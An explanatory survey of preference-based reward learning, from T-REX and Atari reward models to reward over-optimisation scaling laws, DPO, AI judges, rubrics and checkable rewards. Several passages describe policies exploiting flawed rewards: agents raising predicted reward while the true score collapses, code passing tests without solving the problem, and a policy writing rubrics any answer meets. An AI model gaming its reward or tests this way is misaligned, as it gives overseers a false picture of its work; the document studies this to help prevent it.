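To find out what the predictions depended on, they covered small patches of the screen one at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. Most of the results look sensible. In BeamRider, the screen with the highest predicted reward shows the player destroying an enemy ship, and the one with the lowest shows an enemy shot destroying the player's ship. In Enduro, passing a car gets a high predicted reward and falling behind gets a low one.

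But the Enduro network also responded to the odometer, which the researchers left visible when they hid the car's position in the race. The reading rises with distance driven, so it would predict the score fairly well at any skill level. This may partly explain the good extrapolation in Enduro, though the attention maps don't show how much the odometer contributed.

An agent's final score tests a reward less directly. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out that failed reinforcement learning can make a good reward look bad, and that a flawed reward can look good because the agent exploited it. T-REX's Qbert agent, for example, scored highly even though its learned reward extrapolated poorly. Wang and colleagues instead generate a series of steadily better policies from preferred and rejected trajectories, and check whether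 the reward ranks them correctly. Their method assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert, so it would not suit T-REX's suboptimal demonstrations.

Plotting predictions against scores is also a limited check, because the plot covers only the recordings the researchers included. An agent in training searches for whatever behaviour gets the highest prediction, so it has a strong incentive to find anything the reward model badly overrates.

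### Fixed rewards that failed

The endless Pong rallies appeared when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. They found that the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips did not cover. In Pong, the model learned to reward avoiding lost points but not winning them. This makes sense because an untrained player misses the ball most of the time, so the early clips show many lost points and very few won points.

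T-REX's Pong agent failed in a similar way. It tended to play long games that neither side clearly won. All 12 of its demonstrations were defeats. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the demonstrator lost 21 points in every recording and probably took longer to lose them in the better ones. A reward for keeping the ball in play would fit such a ranking fairly well.

Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models, each taken from a successful run. These agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained while the reward model was still changing. One might have expected them to learn faster, since the frozen models had already learned from the full set of labels and the reward should have been accurate from the beginning.

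In the three games where the new agents did much worse (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. The published curves show one run per game, but the pattern is the same in all three.

Each of these reward models had already trained one good agent. During that first run, new comparisons corrected the errors that the agent exploited. The second agent presumably explored differently and found other errors. In the first runs too, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the agents recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

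### Why some rewards held up

| Game | T-REX's predictions beyond the demonstrations | New agent on the frozen reward of Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Track the score | No large drop reported |
| Breakout | Track the score | No large drop reported |
| Enduro | Track the score | No large drop reported |
| Seaquest | Track the score | No large drop reported |
| Space Invaders | Track the score | Not tested |
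| Pong | Weaker match | No large drop reported |
| Qbert | Weaker match | No large drop reported |
| Hero | Weaker match | Much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No plot, but the agent scored 0 | Much worse |
| Private Eye | Not tested | Much worse |

The two sets of results conflict less when compared game by game. T-REX's reward extrapolated well in five games, and freezing the reward did no great harm in the four of those games that Ibarz and colleagues tested. Both methods did badly on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

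In the five games where T-REX's reward extrapolated well, progress is easy to see and mostly goes one way. Bricks and aliens disappear, and cars fall behind. If a reward model has learned that a wall with ten missing bricks is better than a whole one, it will probably score a wall with fifty missing correctly too. T-REX's rule for choosing clips favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, which suits these games well.

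Mazes are different, because the value of a move depends on what the player has already done. Walking left can be useful before the player has the key and a waste of time afterwards. We also learn little about what to do in the later rooms from watching a dozen players get stuck in the first few.

Results from Pong suggest that the range of quality in the data matters too. Ibarz and colleagues' agents won by 19 points on average, so the labels covered winning as well as losing, and freezing the learned reward caused no large drop in performance. The two Pong rewards that failed were learned from players who mostly lost. The difference in data is the most likely explanation because the game was the same, although the training algorithms also differed.

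T-REX's demonstrations came from successive stages of an agent's training, so the differences between them indicated how to score higher. Clips of random play differ mostly by luck, so a reward model learns less from them about what a better player would do.

How much the policy is optimised against the learned reward probably matters as well. Ibarz and colleagues trained for 50 million steps of four frames each, and Brown and colleagues for 50 million frames. If both papers count frames in the same way, Ibarz and colleagues' agents had four times as long to find errors in their frozen rewards. The damage built up during training, so stopping earlier would have hidden some of it. Some of T-REX's success may likewise be due to stopping in time, and scores after much longer training would help test this.

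### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

A reward model can predict people's choices correctly for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic study of this problem. It found that three conditions make the problem worse: irrelevant features that happen to accompany good behaviour, errors in the stated preferences, and a reward model that receives only part of the relevant information.

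All three occur in the Atari work. The score display accompanies good play, so the researchers painted over it. Labelling errors did the most harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The Atari reward models receive four screen images, which may not show what the player did a minute earlier.

When Tien and colleagues trained policies on such rewards, the policies moved away from the behaviour in the training data and got high predicted rewards but low true ones. The same thing happened with the frozen Atari rewards. In the data, the irrelevant feature is correlated with the real goal, so a reward model can predict the rankings about equally well from either. A policy that maximises the reward will increase the feature even where doing so no longer serves the goal.

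In the simple platform game *CoinRun*, for example, the player has to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents trained on this game can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. If people ranked clips from these levels, a reward for running right would predict their choices about as well as a reward for getting the coin. Adding more clips from these levels would not distinguish the two rewards, but adding a few with the coin elsewhere would.

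Testing the reward model on comparisons it hasn't trained on won't reveal the problem either, if those comparisons come from the same levels.

T-REX's Space Invaders reward may have a mild version of this fault. In the screen that the network rated highest, all the aliens were gone, and the network responded mainly to the intact barriers, although they earn no points. It can't have relied on the barriers alone, because they are also intact in the screen it rated lowest, which shows the very start of a game. An agent can keep the barriers intact and still play well, so an agent trained on this reward could do well.

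In text, length is a common feature of this sort. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the edited versions. It did 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edits made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This bias isn't visible in the overall figure, and it can push a policy trained on the reward towards longer summaries than people want.

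### Over-optimisation in language models

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels. In the offline runs, people judged only texts from the original language model. In the online runs, they also judged texts from the policy as it changed, and the reward model learned from those judgments too.

For cheerful and descriptive continuations, the offline model did about as well as the online one, winning 50% of the comparisons on one task and 48% on the other. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the style tasks need so little data. The policies also stayed close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 10 for cheerfulness and 6 for description, so the original labels probably still applied.

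Online labels seemed to matter more for summaries. People preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results, which also gives 65% for news articles. The table is the better source because it comes with a description of the test, in which three people judged each of 1,024 posts or articles.

With that many articles, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. Training each model only once adds a larger uncertainty. In the same table, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels loses to the one trained on 30,000 by 40% to 60%, probably because of chance differences between runs. The judges also belonged to the group of annotators who favoured copied sentences. The researchers noticed that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate, which is more convincing evidence against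 it.

Stiennon and colleagues then measured the effect of optimising a policy further against a fixed reward. They trained policies with different KL penalties on an early version of their reward model, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. With a strong penalty, training improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, the reward model predicted further improvement but people liked the summaries less, an effect called over-optimisation. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

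The most extreme samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the reference model. Over a 48-token summary, that makes each token on average about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, compared with about 1.5 times for the cheerful continuations. A policy this far from the reference model writes almost nothing that the reference model would have written, so the reward model is scoring a kind of text that no annotator compared.

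Rewards that aren't learned can be over-optimised too. Stiennon and colleagues also picked summaries using ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. As they chose from more candidates, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned rewards.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Each point on such a curve requires many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

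They optimised with reinforcement learning, using PPO mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the starting model. The KL divergence of best-of-n from that model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound grows slowly, from about 6 for n = 1,000 to 10 for n = 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward then closely followed

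best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain reaches 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 and is back to zero at 25. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

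Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they already had.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

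Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 above average on the proxy will, on average, have a gold score 2 above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a response with a higher proxy score still has a higher expected gold score.

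The gold reward can fall only if the relation between the proxy and gold scores changes as the policy moves away from the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even in answers that are far too long. They attribute the β term mainly to failures of this kind. In Breakout, by contrast, clearing more bricks is always better, so T-REX's reward could extend the trend without being wrong.

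Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. So length can't be the only feature that these methods exploit.

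All the gold-reward experiments leave out the error that can arise when people's choices don't match what the researchers want, because the gold model's answers are correct by definition. A policy that pleased annotators by copying sentences would look like a complete success in this set-up.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the policy may use. Suppose that the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. They prove that

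gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K and M each limit how much the average reward can rise. Even if the rewards are known perfectly, a policy that moves K from its starting point can raise it by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The logarithm arises because the best of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

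With σ = 1, p = 0.005 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to at most 4.0. If K is 2, the policy can gain at most 2, and more data won't help. If K is 8, the limits from K and from the data are both about 4, and a larger K only adds risk. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, raises the data's limit from 4.0 to just under 4.2. In practice, K should grow with the logarithm of M, so each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence.

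Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

Plain log M explained 99.0%, so its fit in that experiment was almost indistinguishable from the square root's, but the tests on the larger proxies favour the square root. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels made the fits only slightly worse. In all these curves, the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly.

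The results are less informative about training a policy. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses that the original model had written, and they used the gold reward to find the best n, which a developer with real users can't do. They also kept the number of comparisons per prompt at 300, so adding comparisons always meant adding prompts.

Their theory also rules out the extrapolation that T-REX attempted, because it treats each response's reward as independent of the others. Under that assumption, comparisons give no information about a response that was in none of them, and the best estimate of its reward is the average. T-REX works only if rewards follow a pattern that continues beyond the data. Real responses do resemble one another, and *p* represents this only crudely, so a reward model that generalises well might learn more from its data than the formula allows.

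### What fresh labels and the KL penalty cost

Fresh labels correct the errors that the policy is currently exploiting. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit when a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If every new reward model is as reliable near the current policy as the first one was near the start, the final gold reward is higher by βd log k than with a single stage. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The gain can't continue indefinitely, and the assumptions were untested when Gao and colleagues made the estimate. On this account, fresh labels reduce the damage from leaving the training data but not the effect of random errors in the reward model.

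Collecting labels throughout training takes people's time. Collecting them in batches eases this, but the reward then stays fixed between batches, and the policy can over-optimise it in the meantime. People also have to recognise when the policy is exploiting the reward. If they prefer copied sentences, for example, asking them more often reinforces the error.

A KL penalty needs no extra labels, but it limits good changes along with bad ones. In the optimum derived earlier, a response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model, so an excellent response that the reference model would almost never write needs a very high reward to become common.

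Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, so its effect was much the same as stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings. Early stopping is still useful if one knows when to stop, but in practice there is no gold reward to show where the peak is.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk. A policy can change its wording a lot without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so the two methods need different safe limits.

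T-REX used neither fresh labels nor a KL penalty. PPO limits how much the policy changes in one update, but nothing limited how far T-REX's agents could end up from the demonstrations. The demonstrators played badly, so a penalty for moving away from their play would have defeated the purpose of learning to play better than them. Language-model developers start with a model that already writes well, so they have less to gain from moving away from it and more to lose.

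### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that language models, too, can improve by training on pairs in which even the preferred response is weak, because they learn from the difference in quality between the two. In their largest experiment, they paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always counted the larger model's response as better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs did about as well on standard tests as one trained with help from much stronger models.

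Geng and colleagues cite supporting evidence from earlier work by Yao and co-authors, who trained models on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth. The models improved at knowledge puzzles and at writing biographies.

As in T-REX, the learner uses the order of the examples instead of imitating them. But nobody ranked the responses. Geng and colleagues instead assumed that a larger model writes better ones, much as D-REX assumes that a noisier policy plays worse.

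The parallel fails because the learners started with different abilities. The 8-billion-parameter model was already more capable than the models that generated the pairs, so the training may mainly have taught it to use abilities it had from pretraining. T-REX's agents started with no knowledge of the game, and the learned reward had to distinguish good play from mediocre play without examples of good play.

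The improvement therefore doesn't show that a reward learned from weak responses can accurately rank strong ones. A test closer to T-REX's would train a reward model only on pairs of weak responses, have it rank responses that are much better than any in those pairs, and then train a policy on it without a KL penalty.

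## What remains of the design when the separate reward model is replaced?

The method used for Atari and later for InstructGPT has four parts. People compare examples of behaviour, a choice model (the Bradley–Terry formula) connects their answers to scores, a network learns the scores, and a policy is trained to maximise them. Newer methods keep some of these parts and drop others. One builds the reward into the policy itself, while others get it from a judge model, users' reactions, a written list of criteria or a program that checks the answer.

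| Method | Comparisons | Choice model | Learned score | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | By people | Bradley–Terry | Separate network | The network's score |
| Direct preference optimisation | By people or a model | Bradley–Terry | Inside the policy | The comparisons themselves |
| Judge that reasons in writing | By a model, often trained on human comparisons | Usually none | The judge's verdicts or marks | Those verdicts or marks |
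| User reactions | None | Ordered levels of satisfaction | Separate network | Pairs ordered by the network's score |
| Written rubric | Sometimes, when writing the rubric | None | A model's marks for each criterion | The total mark |
| Automatic check | None | None | None | The result of the check |

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model with a short piece of algebra. It starts from the formula derived earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

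r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both. It cancels, which leaves

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))], with s(y) = β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons and the choice model, and drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice, as it was for Atari clips, but training now adjusts the policy's own probabilities.

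In the earlier example, the reference model gave three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the best policy gave them 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Dividing each of the best policy's probabilities by the reference model's and taking logarithms gives −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards minus 1.03. The differences between the rewards are unchanged, and the constant subtracted, which comparisons can't determine, is set by the requirement that probabilities add up to 1.

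Training on each comparison raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to 1 − P, the same factor as in the Atari reward models. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could make the language model degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

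RLHF and DPO share an optimum, but they can behave differently with limited data. In RLHF, the policy writes new responses and the reward model scores them, while standard DPO learns only from responses already in the data set. T-REX also collected all its feedback in advance, but its reward model still scored situations the agent reached that were not in any demonstration.

### What the hidden reward learns

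Any policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, by computing s(y) for a response. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a weighted sum of the network's features for the whole response. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and loss. They did each run with three random seeds and measured how often the reward models ranked unseen pairs correctly.

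| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

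Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models did about as well or better, so "poor" in the paper's title doesn't apply in every case.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to individual tokens. Raising the implicit reward of "I agree" means raising the probability of those words, which may do nothing for "that's right" or even make it less likely. Training an explicit model changes how it weighs features of meaning, most of which the two phrases share. In a small experiment, they trained models to prefer agreement with a statement, using four hand-written ways of agreeing and four of disagreeing. On paraphrases of these answers, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. That is far below chance, so training had made the implicit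 models favor the disagreeing paraphrases.

Implicit models can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them, which is evidence against the competing explanation that they have a harder job because they must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, yet never produced a valid route. All these figures measure ranking accuracy, not the quality of a policy trained either way.

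### When both responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so both can fall together. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and annotators prefer B to A but have not judged C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Gap s(B) − s(A), with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
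| First trained policy | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Second trained policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Both trained policies have the same loss, although one of them mostly produces C, a response that no annotator has seen. A separate reward model would at least have given the policy a score for C.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for when the length-adjusted combined probability of the two responses moves away from its starting value. They also found that a few tokens cause much of the fall in probability. In one model, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst token in a response typically fell by about 10.

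Adding the penalty raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4, as scored by an AI judge, from 21.7% to 25.0%. Ordinary DPO had lowered the model's average on general knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.3 points, while DPO with the penalty raised it by 3.0. On two other models, the win rate rose by one to two points. The penalty was less reliable when added to SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. On one model, it improved the win rate but left the test average 4.8 points below the starting model's, compared with 0.7 points below for SimPO alone.

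### Comparisons made by a model

DPO changes how the comparisons are used but doesn't specify where they come from. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model made the comparisons, for qualities such as harmlessness, and people supplied only written guidelines. The rest of the design can stay the same when a model replaces the human labelers. A model can label far more pairs than contractors can, and can keep labeling throughout training, which was expensive in the Atari systems.

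Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, built a chain of this kind for creative writing. They started with 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict these outcomes, and it got 79% of held-out pairs right. They then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Finally, a policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and a judge compared them in both orders. They dropped any pair whose verdict reversed when the order was swapped, and trained the policy on the rest with DPO.

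Half of the judges gave only an answer, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the large model rated the trained policies, those trained by answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points, and the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803. The second policy then fell to 501 by the end, which looks like over-optimisation.

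This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The large model that rated the policies was itself an answer-only judge, so it may share tendencies with the judges that did better. A limited follow-up with a different rater was inconclusive. It is safer to conclude that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs poorly predicts how well it will train a policy. Rahtz's 2018 results with Atari agents also suggested this.

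### Judges that reason before they answer

Developers have adopted reasoning judges anyway. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used GRPO to train a 235-billion-parameter language model as a judge on human preference data. The report cites several studies in which such judges generalised better than Bradley–Terry reward models. This advantage seems to depend on model size, however. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that conventional reward models were better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but reasoning judges improved much more as size increased from 7 to 32 billion.

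Designs that replace the separate reward model often drop the choice model too. Raychev and colleagues gave their reasoning judges a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. A judge maximises that reward by always naming the more popular response, whether 60% or 99% of people prefer it. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between the two responses' scores would be 0.4 at 60% and 4.6 at 99%.

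A comparison of two responses still has to be converted into a reward for each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge that discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. The judge compares every pair of responses the policy wrote for a prompt, and the system combines the results. For 16 responses, this would require 120 written judgements, whereas a conventional reward model would produce 16 scores. To counter the tendency towards long answers, the system also adjusts the rewards for length and gives good enough responses a bonus for brevity.

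*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on a model from the online retailer Shopee, describes a method that needs less computation. The judge compares the policy's response with a reference answer and can declare a tie. The policy earns 1 for a win or a tie and 0 for a loss, so it gains nothing by winning more convincingly.

Some judges learn without human labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards a judge for giving consistent answers and critiques, and reports better results on standard tests than competing methods. Rewarding consistency removes random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias that the judge applies consistently, such as always preferring the longer response.

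### User reactions and written criteria

A score can also be learned without comparisons. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used people's follow-up messages in real conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A language model sorted the reactions into levels of satisfaction. Dropping the unclear ones left 186,000 responses, each with a level from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

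The reward model predicts the probability that a response exceeds each of the lower three levels. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.7, the expected level. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a fixed zero and range, so it means the same thing for different prompts. User ratings on this scale bring back the problem of harsh and lenient raters, but with many users the differences may partly average out. Collecting the same amount of data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

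The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. On a test where style and length are misleading, it scored 69.7%, while none of the eight conventional models scored above 62.8%. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 labels based on such complaints, but without those corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs where refusing was right was 28.5% instead of 90.4%.

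A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, which a language model checks one by one. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the first and last, it scores 7 out of 10. A rubric resembles the hand-written reward formula that learning from comparisons was meant to replace. But a language model can apply a criterion such as "explains why the refund was late", which would have been useless in a formula for a robot's sensors.

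*Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on prompts with about seven expert-written yes-or-no criteria each. On 81 test prompts, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average response length fell by a third. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the checkpoint that performed best out of ten on those same prompts. The average rubric score in training rose until the third pass through the data and then declined.

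A ranking can still shape the reward when a rubric replaces the reward model. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model saw seven responses to each prompt, ordered from best to worst, and wrote three to five weighted criteria that stayed fixed while the policy trained. As in T-REX, ranked examples produce a fixed rule for scoring new behaviour, but a person can read and correct this one.

If the policy writes its own rubric, it can set criteria that any answer would meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) therefore also rewards the policy for satisfying a rubric it did not write.

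### Rewards that a program can check

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the right one. For code, it can run tests. People still have to supply the problems, answers and tests, but nobody ranks anything, and the choice model and learned score are gone. The only part of the design that remains is a policy trained to maximise a number.

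When a program checks answers in place of a reward model, its closest equivalent in the Atari work is the game score, which Christiano and colleagues hid from their reward model and used only to train the agents they compared theirs with. Engineers decide how much reward a correct answer earns, so the size of the reward no longer reflects how much annotators agree. A program can also reward the wrong thing, as Qbert's scoring does when an agent repeatedly lures the enemy Coily off the pyramid, or as a set of tests does when code passes them without solving the problem.

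Learned rewards can be useful even for tasks whose answers can be checked. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) built a Bradley–Terry reward model that reads a few example comparisons along with the responses and adapts its scores to those examples. More examples raised its accuracy on one standard test from 60.5% to 70.8%. When they used such a model to train a policy in mathematics, the policy's accuracy was over 2.5 points higher than with the answer checker's reward. One possible reason is that when all the responses are right or all are wrong, the checker gives them the same reward and the policy learns nothing, while a graded score can still distinguish between them.

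### Where preference rewards are still used

By 2026, developers mostly chose the type of reward according to whether a program could check the answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls rule-based and verifier-based rewards the dominant way to improve mathematical and logical reasoning, and describes learned preference rewards as the method for open-ended prompts.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* follows this pattern, with a separate RLHF stage that uses human preferences about helpfulness, a public collection of votes comparing chatbots, and synthetic safety data. The smaller of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) has no such stage and is trained only with imitation and checkable rewards.

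*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models altogether. The company uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and is trained to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports better performance from only a small set of human annotations. Ziegler and colleagues tried in 2019 to use one network as both policy and reward model, but failed because they had too few labels. A model that can already reason about quality needs fewer labels, although a policy that judges itself may miss its own mistakes.

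The single-number Bradley–Terry network has become less common in these systems, but human preferences still shape chat, writing and safety, often through the data that trains a judge. These reports come from companies that publish their training methods, and other companies may use different ones.

### The language-model recipe applied to a game

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, brought the method back to video games. They used *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox team combat game in which players start each match by crossing an island to one of three launch pads. They wanted to train an agent to always go to a chosen pad, using only the screen as input and controlling the full gamepad.

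Training followed the same order as for a chatbot:

1. A network modelled on GPT-2, with 103 million parameters, learned to predict players' moves from 9,875 hours of recorded play. It then reached a pad in 56% of attempts.
2. It imitated 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, which raised this to 89%. Without the general training, it was about 80%.
3. The agent made 1,000 more attempts, and a program ranked them. The chosen pad came first, then the other pads, then failures, with faster attempts ahead of slower ones.
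4. A reward model, built on the agent's own network, learned from pairs of these attempts with the Bradley–Terry loss.
5. The agent trained on one score per attempt for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play.

The reward model passed 90% accuracy with only about 100 comparisons, and always did better than one that started from random features. Pretraining gave language reward models the same advantage, which the Atari networks of 2017 lacked. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many pairs in under an hour, though no person did so here.

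They rescaled the reward to run from 0 to 1, a step they call crucial. They also found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they trained only the network's last layer.

The agent learned to go to the left pad reliably, but with the right pad as the goal, it succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training. The reward was probably not at fault, because after imitation the agent almost never reached the right pad from the two starting points on the right-hand side. In half of its attempts, it therefore had almost no successes to learn from. Agents trained without demonstrations had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge in 2018, where they never scored any points. Jelley and colleagues solved it by having the agent first imitate the 20% of its recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest. It then learned to reach the right pad within the same day of training.
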